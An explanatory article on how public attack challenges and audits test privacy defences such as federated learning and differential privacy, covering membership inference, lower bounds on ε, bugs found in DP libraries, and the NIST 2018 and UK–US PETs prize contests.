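# Public attack challenges as audits of privacy defences

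## Privacy defences, the claims made for them and the attacks they face

A privacy defence is a method that lets people use data while limiting what anyone can learn about the individuals in it. Hospitals, banks, statistics offices and technology companies rely on such methods, and the designers make claims about how much protection the methods give. Public attack challenges test those claims. The organisers publish a defended system or its output, and outside teams try to extract private information from it.

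Cancer research shows the need for these defences. In October 2024 four American cancer centres (Fred Hutch in Seattle, Dana-Farber in Boston, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Johns Hopkins centre in Baltimore) announced the Cancer AI Alliance, a project to train shared models on the patient records of all four. A centre that treats only a few patients with a rare cancer cannot learn much from its own files. Pooling the files is slow and legally awkward because each study across centres needs its own protocol and transfer agreement, according to Fred Hutch's *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025). The alliance therefore chose a technique that leaves the records at each centre. It opened its platform in October 2025 with eight research projects and, by Dana-Farber's count, data on more than 1 million patients.

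### Federated learning

The technique is federated learning, which means training one model on data held by several parties, who exchange model updates and not the data. A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit the examples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the usual procedure, federated averaging, in *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*:

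1. A central server sends the current model to every participant, or client.
2. Each client trains the model on its own records, which changes the weights.
3. Each client sends its changed weights back. This is the model update.
4. The server averages the updates into a new shared model and starts again, until the model is accurate enough.

If three hospitals return the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for one weight, the new shared value is their average, 0.4. The server does this for every weight in the model, often millions of them, in every round.

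Patient records never leave the hospital's network, but each hospital computes its update from them, so the update and the finished model both carry traces of the records. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) collected demonstrations of both leaks in *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024). Hitaj and colleagues trained a second model that reproduced handwritten digits from the updates alone, and Zhu and colleagues later recovered nearly perfect copies of training images from the updates of four different models. Using only finished models, Haim and colleagues recovered training pictures from an image classifier, and Carlini and colleagues recovered passages of training text from GPT-2, an early language model. Attacks on a finished model work whether or not its developers used federated learning.

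### Input privacy and output privacy

Privacy defences are of two kinds, one for each place an attacker can target. Input privacy protects the data during the computation, and output privacy limits what the finished model or result reveals about them.

For input privacy, the participants can hide their updates from the server while still letting it compute the average. One way is secret sharing. Suppose that three hospitals hold the values 5, 3 and 4 for some weight. The first splits its 5 into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, say 12, −9 and 2, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The second splits 3 into −4, 6 and 1, and the third splits 4 into 7, 2 and −5. Each hospital now adds up the pieces it holds, which gives 15, −1 and −2, and passes only that sum to the server. The server adds the sums, gets 12, divides by three and has the correct average of 4 without having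 seen any hospital's own value. (Real schemes draw the pieces in such a way that a single piece reveals nothing at all about the secret.)

Homomorphic encryption similarly lets the server add up encrypted updates that it cannot read. In its simplest form, it requires another participant to hold the key and not collude with the server. A third option, the secure enclave, is a protected area inside a processor that computes on data the machine's owner cannot see. It is faster, but as NIST points out, everyone then has to trust the company that made the processor.

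None of these methods changes the average, so the shared model reveals as much about a patient after encrypted training as after ordinary training. This is why Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) treat cryptography and output privacy as complementary. With only two hospitals, each can subtract its own contribution from the total to get the other's, however good the encryption was. Output privacy needs another tool, usually random noise.

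### Differential privacy

The strongest known form of output privacy, according to NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, is differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. A randomised procedure K satisfies it if, for every two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

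Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

K could be a survey tabulation or the entire training of a model. The condition also holds with D₁ and D₂ exchanged, so neither adding nor removing a person makes any result much more likely. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely a result can become, and a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. The second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

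A survey technique from 1965 illustrates the formula. Before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question, the respondent flips a coin in private. On heads, the respondent tells the truth. On tails, a second flip decides the answer. People whose true answer is yes will therefore say yes three times in four, and those whose true answer is no will say yes one time in four. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1, with δ = 0. A "yes" on the form is only weak evidence about the respondent, who can always attribute it to the coin.

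When δ is zero, seeing the output can multiply an attacker's odds that a given person is in the data by at most e^ε. This gives the following limits for other values of ε.

| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | A belief of 50% can rise to | A belief of 1% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 0.1 the attacker learns almost nothing. At ε = 1 an even guess can become a fairly good one, but a remote suspicion stays remote. At ε = 10 the formula allows the attacker to become nearly certain about someone they had hardly suspected. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) propose that the data holder decide what odds would be tolerable and convert them into a value of ε.

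These figures are upper bounds that hold even against an attacker who knows every record in the dataset except one. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) argues that in many settings such an attacker is far too strong to guide a real choice of ε, so people disagree about what a large value means. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a 2023 NIST draft finalised in March 2025, Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. They add that many deployments have used values up to 20, and that experiments at the upper end have not always found meaningful privacy. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) is more critical, arguing that the relaxed versions of DP in common use barely reduce a data holder's need to check the output afterwards.

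Cyffers (2025) argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that the difficulty lies in estimating privacy risk at all, and that rival methods face it too. Her example extends the coin-flip survey to a question with 3,790 possible answers, the number of available emoji. To report the true answer three times in four, as the original survey does, the procedure needs an ε of about 9.3. At the original ε of 1.1, it would return a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time. The same ε can therefore mean quite different things in different settings. It seems that at ε = 10 the formula no longer rules out a damaging disclosure, but does not show that one will happen either. Attacks can supply some of the missing information, and auditors can use an attack's success to calculate a minimum value for ε.

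How much protection a stated ε gives also depends on δ and on the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as "one person's data". A procedure that picks one person out of n at random and publishes that person's full record can satisfy the definition if δ is larger than 1/n, so a sensible δ is far smaller than that. The unit matters because a guarantee for single taxi trips hides any one trip, but many trips together may still reveal a passenger's home address. Liu and Smith (2023) explain in *On privacy and personalization in federated learning* that the right unit in federated learning depends on what the clients are. Protecting each client protects a person when the clients are mobile phones, but when they are hospitals, the patients need the protection, so each hospital should apply DP to its own records.

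The standard method for machine learning is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It limits how far any single example can move the model in each training step and adds random noise to the step. The developer then calculates ε from the amount of noise and the number of steps.

The noise reduces accuracy, a problem called the privacy–utility trade-off. The loss can be small for simple models such as logistic regression but severe for large neural networks. Cyffers cites about 90% accuracy for the best ordinary model on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, compared with 39.2% for one trained entirely with DP at ε = 8. Designers who need a useful model therefore have a strong reason to let ε grow. Liu and Smith, whose system won a first prize for pandemic forecasting in a UK–US government challenge, set ε above 500. At that level the formula gives no guarantee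 of practical value, and Liu and Smith said openly that they were using the noise as an empirical defence, meaning one supported by tests against attacks rather than by a proof.

### What attackers try to learn

The attacks in this field have four main goals.

**Membership inference** is an attempt to tell whether a given record was in the data used to train a model or make a release. If the cancer centres trained a model only on patients with pancreatic cancer, anyone who established that a colleague's record was in the training data would learn the diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to fit the records they were trained on a little better than new ones. An attacker with black-box access, who sees only the model's outputs, can look for unusually confident predictions. One with white-box access, who sees the internals, can also check how much further training on the record would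 change the model. As *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) explains, the change is small if the model has already learned from the record.

In **attribute inference**, an attacker who knows some details about a person works out a hidden one. An employer who knows a worker's age, sex and dates of sick leave might use a hospital's model to work out whether the worker has HIV. Not every correct guess is a leak, however. If a study finds that most patients with a certain lung disease have smoked, a reader can guess that a neighbour with the disease smoked too, and the guess would be just as good if the neighbour had never taken part in the study. Differential privacy limits only what an attacker learns because a particular person's data was included, so it does not prevent such guesses and is not meant to.

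**Reconstruction** recovers the records themselves, wholly or in part. Examples include the digits that Hitaj and colleagues recovered from model updates and the text recovered from GPT-2. With patient data, reconstruction would produce rows of ages, diagnoses and treatments close enough to the originals to do harm.

**Re-identification** means putting a name back on a record after it has been removed. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched the sex, birth date and postal code in a set of nameless medical records against public voter rolls. The people she identified included William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. She later estimated that those three details uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

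How serious each attack is depends on the data. A neighbour who saw a baby already knows that the mother is in the national register of births, so confirming her membership reveals nothing new, but exposing the hidden details in her record might. Cummings and colleagues point out that much of the theory behind DP concerns membership, although in many settings people worry more about their sensitive attributes.

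### The parts of a privacy claim

Dana-Farber said in its announcement of the cancer platform that federated learning "preserves anonymity of individual data". The alliance also removes identifying details from the records it uses. The quoted privacy claim leaves out nearly everything a tester would need, though it comes from a press release, not a technical specification. NIST gives a similar example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify anyone in a database.

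A privacy claim is a statement of what a specified kind of attacker cannot learn from a system or data release. It has four parts: who attacks, what they can see, what stays hidden from them, and with what certainty. The first two, together with what the attacker can do and already knows, make up the threat model. For the cancer centres, a complete claim might be that a researcher at one centre, who receives every version of the shared model and holds the full medical record of a patient treated elsewhere, cannot reliably tell whether that record was in the training data. Under this claim, a researcher who wrongly named 1% of the patients outside the training data would correctly name at most 3% of those in it.

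A privacy claim can be tested only if it specifies the attacker, what the attacker sees, what stays hidden and the level of certainty. If it does not specify the attacker and a team succeeds by playing a dishonest server, the designers can answer that they had always assumed an honest one. If it does not state what the attacker sees, they can reject an attack that used the model's weights by saying that only its predictions were meant to be public. If it does not say what stays hidden, it is unclear whether detecting a patient's presence in the data counts as a breach or only recovering the patient's record does. Without a level of certainty, nobody can tell success from luck, because guessing by coin flip would also identify about half of the members, while wrongly labelling about half of the non-members as members.

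Who the attacker might be is seldom obvious. In a federated system, Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool told NIST, it could be an eavesdropper on the connection or one of the participants, and an attacker could also go after the central server. Cummings and colleagues worked through a real release, a synthetic (that is, artificially generated) version of about 166,000 Israeli birth records from 2014, which the country's health ministry published in 2024 with an ε of 9.98. They described three plausible attackers, all of whom see the published data and the ministry's other statistics:

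| Attacker | What it knows about people in the register | What it might want |
|---|---|---|
| Health service organisation | Complete records of its own members | The records of everyone else |
| Chain of baby shops | A baby's sex and birth date, from purchases | Other details, such as how many children the mother has had |
| Curious individual | Nothing from the register | A neighbour's record, or anyone's |

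One value of ε covers all three attacks, but the practical risk from each may differ greatly. The ministry's designers based their upper limit of 10 on earlier releases elsewhere. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the designers could have carried out these attacks, on paper or in practice, and shown the people affected what an ε of 9.98 meant.

Even specialists can misread a privacy guarantee when part of it is missing or vague. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 experts on DP, who agreed that any organisation using it should disclose ε, δ and the unit of privacy. The paper describes a release whose confusing description of its unit led DP researchers to believe that the guarantee was weaker than claimed, until the release's authors explained it.

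European regulators have also begun to include the attacker in the legal test. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines on anonymisation. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can be anonymous for one party and personal data for another under these guidelines, depending on what each could realistically do with it. The draft asks organisations to document their testing, but Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) object in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that it does not say how to design such a test or how much its result should count. They distinguish formal evidence, such as a DP proof, from empirical evidence, which comes from attacks, and indirect evidence, such as documentation of how a developer built the model.

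Attack challenges produce the empirical kind. Blue teams build the defences, and red teams attack them. In the UK–US challenge that Liu and Smith entered, blue teams had to train a model on divided data with end-to-end privacy protection. The judges weighed the red teams' findings alongside the measured performance, the code and the written reports, according to CDEI's *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2023). Other contests have no competing blue teams. In a 2025 exercise, NIST supplied models trained under different privacy conditions, first on soybean data and then on cancer data, and invited the public to attack them.

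## What a successful attack proves and what a failed one does not

The word "audit" has at least three meanings among people who work on privacy, which Damien Desfontaines separates by profession in *Three kinds of "privacy auditing"*. For a compliance specialist, an audit is a review of procedures in which an outsider asks how an organisation handles deletion requests or trains new staff, reads the documents and compares the answers with a checklist. For a red team, it is an attempt to get personal data out of a working system, for instance by recovering records from an "anonymised" dataset. For a differential privacy researcher, it is an experiment that puts a lower bound on an algorithm's ε.

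When an organisation announces that it has passed an audit, the type of audit matters. A compliance review can establish that a hospital has a sound anonymisation policy without testing whether the anonymisation works. Public attack challenges do test this, and if the organisers count the right and wrong guesses, they can also estimate ε from the results.

### Why the evidence is one-sided

A privacy claim covers every attacker of a certain kind, so one counterexample refutes it. The claim imagined earlier for the cancer centres was that a researcher who wrongly names 1% of the patients outside the training data can correctly name at most 3% of those in it. A researcher who correctly names 10% at the same error rate has refuted that claim, provided the result was not luck and the researcher kept to the threat model. A researcher who names 2% has shown only that one method failed on one model,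 and a better method may still succeed.

In tests on image classifiers trained with DP-SGD, a stronger attack raised the estimated minimum ε by up to three times, although the training method was no less private than before (*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, 2025). An audit can even miss a known defect. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) examined three typical programming errors in DP-SGD, one of which biased the noise. Auditing directly with ε and δ did not detect that error, but a finer analysis of the attack's mistakes did.

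A failed attack still provides some evidence about a defence, but how much depends on the attack. If the attack works well against an undefended version of the same system, its failure against the defended one suggests that the defence helped, at least against that attack. The designers cannot conclude that the defence would stop a different attack or an adapted version of the same one.

For some tasks, theory can rule out a whole family of defences at once. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that succeed against every method with a certain accuracy, however it adds noise. In its main example, someone publishes estimated averages of d measurements for a population, based on a sample of n people, where d is larger than n. If the typical error of each average is much smaller than √d/n standard deviations, an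 attacker who knows the true averages can, with high probability, identify at least one person in the sample, while the probability of wrongly accusing an outsider is at most 1/(2n). With 100 people and 10,000 measurements, √d/n equals 1, so even fairly rough averages can give someone away. A designer who promises both this level of accuracy and protection against membership inference must therefore be wrong, regardless of how the code works.

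### From an attack's success to a minimum ε

Membership inference fits the definition of differential privacy exactly. Let D₁ be a dataset that contains the target's record, let D₂ be the same dataset without it, and let S be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to answer "member". Then Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), the share of members it identifies. Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S] is its false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly accuses. With these names, the definition becomes

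TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

and solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

An auditor who measures the two rates can therefore calculate a minimum value for ε. If that minimum exceeds the value the designers stated, their claim is false. The guarantee must hold for every attack, dataset and record, so the auditor can choose the combination that makes the attack easiest.

Suppose a team tests its attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The attack correctly identifies 100 of the members and mistakes 10 of the non-members for members, so the TPR is 10% and the FPR is 1%. If δ is small enough to ignore, ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3.

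This figure treats the measured rates as exact, but ten false accusations are a small number, and another 1,000 non-members might have produced 15. Auditors therefore replace each rate with a cautious limit. Most use the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of heads in a series of coin flips) to find which true rates could plausibly have produced the observed count. For 95% confidence overall, the auditor accepts a 2.5% risk of error on each rate. The TPR is then at least 8.2% and the FPR at most 1.8%, which reduces the minimum ε from 2.3 to about 1.5. The result still refutes a claim of ε = 1 but no longer refutes a claim of ε = 2.

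The same calculation limits what any test can show. The best possible attack names every member and no non-members, but 1,000 correct answers about non-members are still compatible with a true FPR of up to 0.37%. A perfect score on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members therefore demonstrates only that ε is at least 5.6. More trials raise this ceiling very slowly:

| Perfect score on this many members and as many non-members | Largest minimum ε at 95% confidence |
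|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.5 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of members and non-members tested adds about 2.3 to the largest ε that an attack can refute. To refute a claim of ε = 200, a team would need a perfect score on roughly 10⁸⁷ members and as many non-members, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. An attacker could therefore identify every person in the training data of such a system without refuting the formal claim. The same is true of Liu and Smith's pandemic forecaster, whose ε is above 500. An attack on a system like that tests how well the noise protects people in practice. The results that matter are then the attack's TPR and FPR, and an attack can refute a claim about those rates.

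### Why average accuracy hides leakage

The simplest score for a membership attack is its accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right. In the example above, the attack is right about 100 members and 990 non-members, so its accuracy is 54.5%. That sounds little better than flipping a coin. Another attack could reach the same accuracy in a very different way:

| | Cautious attack | Indiscriminate attack |
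|---|---|---|
| Members named | 100 of 1,000 | 545 of 1,000 |
| Non-members named | 10 of 1,000 | 455 of 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Share of accusations that are correct | 91% | 54.5% |
| Minimum ε, before confidence limits | 2.3 | 0.18 |

The indiscriminate attack reveals a little about everybody and puts nobody at much risk. The cautious attack reveals almost nothing about most people, but it is right about 100 of the 110 people it labels as members, or 91%. That figure depends on the test having equal numbers of members and non-members, and it falls when members are rare. The defence has failed for those 100 members, but the average doesn't show this because it also includes 1,900 other people.

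Researchers often report the true positive rate (TPR) at a low fixed false positive rate (FPR), such as 1% or 0.1%, according to *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026). For an FPR of 1%, the attacker ranks all records by how much they look like members and sets a threshold that only 1% of non-members exceed. The TPR is the share of members above that threshold. Differential privacy limits this rate directly. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no attack can have a TPR above about 2.7% at an FPR of 1%, or above about 0.27% at an FPR of 0.1%.

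Measuring such low rates requires a large test set. Among 1,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% means that one is wrongly identified as a member, and under the confidence limit used above, the true rate could be more than five times as high. A contest with a few hundred test records can provide some evidence of how an attack performs at an FPR of 1% or 10%, but hardly any at 0.1%.

### One training run in place of thousands

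The confidence limits assume that the trials are independent, meaning that success on one guess does not make success on another more likely. The safest way to ensure this is to train a new model for every guess, half of the models with the target record and half without. The worked example would then need 2,000 models, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large modern one. Red teams in a contest usually receive only a few finished models and make many guesses about each. If one training run fits its data unusually closely, all the guesses about that model become more accurate, and the usual formula overstates how much evidence they provide.

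Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) avoid the problem in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. Their auditor selects a set of test records, flips a separate coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, and trains one model. The auditor then ranks the records by how strongly the model's outputs suggest that it was trained on them, guesses "included" for the highest-ranked records and "left out" for the lowest-ranked, and makes no guess about the rest.

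If the training satisfies DP with δ = 0, each guess has at most an e^ε/(e^ε + 1) chance of being right, which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given total than if the guesses were independent and each had that maximum chance, even though the records influence one another inside the model. The auditor can therefore use the binomial distribution, with a small correction if δ is positive. If 800 out of 1,000 guesses are right, for example, ε is at least about 1.25 with 95% confidence.

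The drawback is a looser bound. Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4. With access to the weights at every training step, they showed that ε was at least 1.8. *UniAud* (2025) gives a lower bound of only about 1.3 for black-box access, with the same proven ε of 4 and 1,000 test records. The true ε for the particular training run could lie anywhere between the audit's lower bound and the proof's upper bound.

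Better attacks can close some of this gap, but not all of it. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that single-run audits have three blind spots, and illustrate each with a procedure that has no finite ε at all:

- **A few badly protected people.** The procedure publishes one random person's full record, as in the earlier example about δ. The auditor needs many guesses but has learned nothing about anyone else.
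- **Rare disasters.** The procedure usually publishes nothing, but occasionally it publishes the entire dataset. A single run will probably miss this.
- **Interference.** Each person contributes a 0 or a 1, and the procedure publishes only whether the sum is odd or even. An attacker who knows every other entry can work out the last one, and DP has to protect against such an attacker. In a single-run audit the other entries are unknown too, so the published answer is no help.

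In all three cases even the best single-run auditor does little or no better than chance. Audits with many runs can get as close as desired to the true ε if the auditor chooses the right datasets. For DP-SGD, Keinan and colleagues consider interference the main remaining obstacle, because each training step adds together the effects of many records. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) also finds that single-run audits are feasible only under certain conditions.

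Auditors can also report a minimum ε that is too high. An attack gives each record a score, and the auditor chooses the threshold above which a score counts as "member". Many auditors have tried a range of thresholds on their results and reported the highest ε, without adjusting the confidence limits. Some thresholds give a high ε by chance, so the reported value is biased upwards. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) recalculated the results of earlier audits and obtained valid bounds that were 5% to 93% lower. The uncorrected bounds exceeded the proven maximum up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allowed. Single-run audits have the same problem when the auditor chooses the number of guesses after seeing the results.

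The error of choosing a threshold on the same data used to calculate the audit result went unnoticed because most results fall so far below the theoretical maximum that an inflated one still looks plausible. The error matters when someone uses an audit to claim that a system breaks its privacy guarantee, since a correct system may fail. An auditor can avoid the bias by choosing the threshold on separate data, or by using stricter confidence limits for every threshold tried. A contest that ranks teams by the best of many submissions should likewise use fresh records for the final score.

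The members and non-members must also be alike in every other respect. Researchers who study language models often cannot retrain them, so they treat documents from before the model's training cutoff as members and later ones as non-members. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a medical study without random assignment. The older and newer documents differ in topic and style, so an attack can score well by recognising newer documents, even if the model has memorised nothing. Contest organisers who control the training can avoid this by deciding at random which records to include, so that a high score is evidence about the model rather than the choice of test records.

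### Why proven defences need testing

A proof of differential privacy applies to an algorithm as specified, but the program that processes people's data may do something different. In 2022, researchers published Backpropagation Clipping, a training method related to DP-SGD, with its code. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, it reached 98.9% accuracy with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001, beating the state of the art by a factor of about 30.

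Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested the program in *Debugging Differential Privacy*. They took one extra image of a digit, gave it a wrong label and put a checkerboard pattern in its corner to make it stand out. They trained 100,000 models with this image in the training data and 100,000 without it. Their attack used only each finished model's error on the image, and classified the image as a "member" if the error was below a threshold. To avoid the selection bias described above, they had chosen the image and the threshold using other models, which they discarded.

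The attack was right about 4,922 of the models trained with the image and wrong about 174 of those trained without it. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value, with a probability of error below one in ten billion. Training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

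This attack was only 52.4% accurate. A system that really had an ε of 0.21 could allow up to 55%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed a problem. The evidence of a problem was the ratio between the attack's TPR of 4.9% and its FPR of 0.17%.

The cause was a mistake in calculating the noise. DP-SGD and similar methods process images in batches, here of 4,096, and add noise in proportion to the influence one image can have. The program had already divided each image's contribution by the batch size before limiting it. The formula for the noise then divided by the batch size again, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The designers accepted the finding and began correcting the code. They were experienced, and included Joseph Near and David Darais, who later wrote NIST's guidelines for evaluating DP. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar errors. They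 also pointed out that if they had failed to expose the leak with their chosen image, this would not have confirmed the model's privacy, because the guarantee covers every possible image.

Tests of this kind reveal that something is wrong but not where. Cebere and colleagues therefore built a tool that inspects the program's internal steps, a method they call grey-box auditing. The tool runs the program on one dataset and records the result of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program again, with the same random numbers, on a dataset that differs in one person's record, and makes each noisy step return the recorded result. Everything outside the noisy steps should now be identical in both runs. Any difference means that private data has leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on it.

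The tool also compares the inputs to the noisy steps. Suppose a program counts the people in a dataset, doubles the count and adds only enough noise to hide a change of 1. Adding a fourth person to a dataset of three raises the doubled count by 2, from 6 to 8, so the noise is too weak.

Cebere and colleagues applied the tool to 12 open-source DP libraries and found 13 privacy violations. These are some of them:

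| Library | Error |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | One function limited extreme values in the data, then calculated its result from the original data anyway |
| Diffprivlib | Linear regression set its noise using only the lower limit of a variable and ignored the upper one |
| Synthcity | Under one setting, the noise in a synthetic data method fell to zero |
| MOSTLY AI | The program made two noisy measurements but counted the privacy cost of one, so the true cost could be 2ε |
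| Private-PGM | A method underestimated the influence of one record when the developers moved it from the original research code, which had the correct value |
| Opacus | DP-SGD used the exact number of records, which is itself private if the guarantee covers adding or removing a person |

The Opacus error matters mainly for small datasets, whereas the one in Synthcity can completely remove a result's protection. The tool found the opposite kind of error in SmartNoise SQL, which reported a weaker guarantee than it could have. It also tested parts of JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, OpenDP, PipelineDP and Google's DP library, and found no violations.

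The count of 13 is a minimum because the auditors stopped at the first error they found in each implementation. Most of the errors were in what Erb and Fitzsimons, in *Research post*, call "the glue", the ordinary code around the noisy steps. Looking inside the code makes errors much easier to find, but it still cannot show that a program has none. Cebere and colleagues describe their method as sound but not complete: an error it reports is a real flaw in the program, but a clean result covers only the datasets and the paths through the program that they tried.

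### Expert review in NIST's 2018 contests

Organisers can also check a privacy claim by reading the proof and the code. NIST did this in its first contests on differential privacy, described in *Challenge Design and Lessons Learned from the 2018 Differential Privacy Challenges* (Ridgeway, Theofanos and colleagues, 2021). After a competition for written proposals in 2018, NIST ran three programming matches from October 2018 to May 2019. Teams wrote differentially private programs that turned real records, from San Francisco's open data and the 1940 US census, into synthetic ones. The organisers scored the synthetic records by how closely they resembled the originals, at values of ε between 0.01 and 10.

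Only the original data could get a perfect score, so a team could score higher by breaking differential privacy, on purpose or by accident. A panel of ten experts guarded against this in two stages. During the first weeks of a match, at least three of them checked each team's algorithm and proof for obvious errors. Passing this check multiplied a team's score by 1,000, so teams effectively had to pass it. In the final stage, two reviewers read each team's source code and proof, and discussed any concerns with the rest of the panel. A team that failed could not win a prize in that match.

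Nine teams reached the final stage of the second match, but only six passed the review, four of them after a discussion by the full panel. Ridgeway and colleagues report that the final check caught "a variety of subtle mistakes". One warning sign was a program that seemed to give the same result on every run, since DP requires random noise. The panel rejected entries of this kind, though after a full examination it passed one whose scores repeated exactly.

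Expert review can establish more than attacks can, because a correct proof covers all datasets and attackers, including those nobody would think to test. But it depends on the reviewers understanding the code. In one case, a misleading function name made them see a violation that wasn't there. In others, they recognised that a program broke differential privacy, but the code was so complex that they struggled to find every fault and explain it to the team.

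A review also applies only to the version the reviewers read. PrivBayes, which one prize-winning team used, later appeared in the libraries Synthcity and dpmm, and Cebere and colleagues found violations in both versions. They found none in three implementations of MST, which was developed from the first-place entry.

Ridgeway and colleagues recommend that future contests add an automated black-box test to catch errors that the experts miss and to correct false alarms. They warn that research prototypes often crash on unusual input. If one person's record can make a program crash, the crash reveals that the record was there, and the program technically violates DP. An automated test would report this violation, although contests are rarely meant to find such flaws.

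## How the UK–US prize challenges set attackers against defenders

NIST's 2018 contests relied on expert reviewers to find faults in a defence. The UK and US governments' Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges, which ran from July 2022 to March 2023, added red teams that competed for their own prizes. Several red teams attacked each finalist's system before the judges decided the ranking.

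The British organisers were CDEI and Innovate UK, the national innovation agency. NIST and the National Science Foundation funded the American side, and the company DrivenData ran the testing platform for both. The two sides set the same tasks but held separate competitions, and nobody could enter both. The combined prize pool was $1.6 million (£1.3 million), according to the governments' announcement, *At Summit for Democracy, the United Kingdom and the United States Announce Winners* (2023).

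Blue teams had to build federated learning systems with both input and output privacy. They could use any software technique, but not secure enclaves or other special hardware, because the organisers wanted to run every entry on identical machines (Innovate UK, *Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief*, 2022).

### Two tasks on artificial data

The first task was to spot anomalous payments, which might point to fraud or money laundering. SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, supplied artificial records of about a month's transactions among 50 institutions. These records and the banks' account records came to about 4 million rows in total.

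For each payment, SWIFT's table listed the amount, currency and time, the names and addresses of the payer and payee, and a label of anomalous or normal. The banks' tables held a flag for every account, with values such as "closed", "frozen", "under monitoring" or "beneficiary deceased". If someone pays money into a frozen account, SWIFT sees the amount and the account number, but only the payee's bank knows that the account is frozen.

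This makes the task harder than in the earlier hospital examples, where each hospital holds complete records of its own patients and a server can simply average the updates. Here SWIFT and a bank each hold part of the information about one payment, and SWIFT's model needs to learn from the flag, which the bank has to keep confidential. The teams therefore had to design their own ways of exchanging information.

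For the second task, the University of Virginia's Biocomplexity Institute simulated an epidemic among 7.7 million artificial residents of Virginia. DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge* pages describe a network of 181 million contacts, with the place, time and length of each. The teams received 56 days of health records and had to predict who would have a symptomatic infection during the next seven days. Simulated people who had infections without symptoms could infect others, but the data showed them as healthy until they recovered.

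The organisers divided Virginia by county into as many as ten districts. Each district had all the data on its own residents, including where they went outside its borders, but not on their contacts with residents of other districts, even though those contacts also spread the disease.

Only about 0.3% of the population became infected in the final week, as Liu and Smith report. A model that predicted "not infected" for everybody would be right 99.7% of the time and would be useless. The organisers therefore scored both tasks by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). A model ranks all people or payments from most to least suspicious, and the score is

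AUPRC = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

where Pₙ (precision) is the share of true cases among the first n on the list, and Rₙ (recall) is the share of all true cases found by that point. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random one scores roughly the share of true cases in the data, which is about 0.003 in the pandemic task.

### From concept paper to finalist

In the first phase, blue teams described their planned system in a paper of up to ten pages, with a proof or an informal argument for its privacy. The organisers specified which data was sensitive and asked the teams to consider attackers ranging from "honest-but-curious" participants, who follow the procedure but study everything they receive, to malicious ones, who do not follow it. Within that range, each team chose its own threat model and wrote its own privacy claim. A red team might therefore refute an ambitious claim about one system but not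 a modest claim about another system that leaked more.

The American side received over 50 papers, according to Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge*. In the second phase, from October 2022 to late January 2023, each team turned its plan into two working programs, one that trained an ordinary model on the pooled data and one that trained the private, federated version. DrivenData ran both on data the teams had never seen. It repeated the federated training with the data split into different numbers of parts, and measured running time, memory and network traffic.

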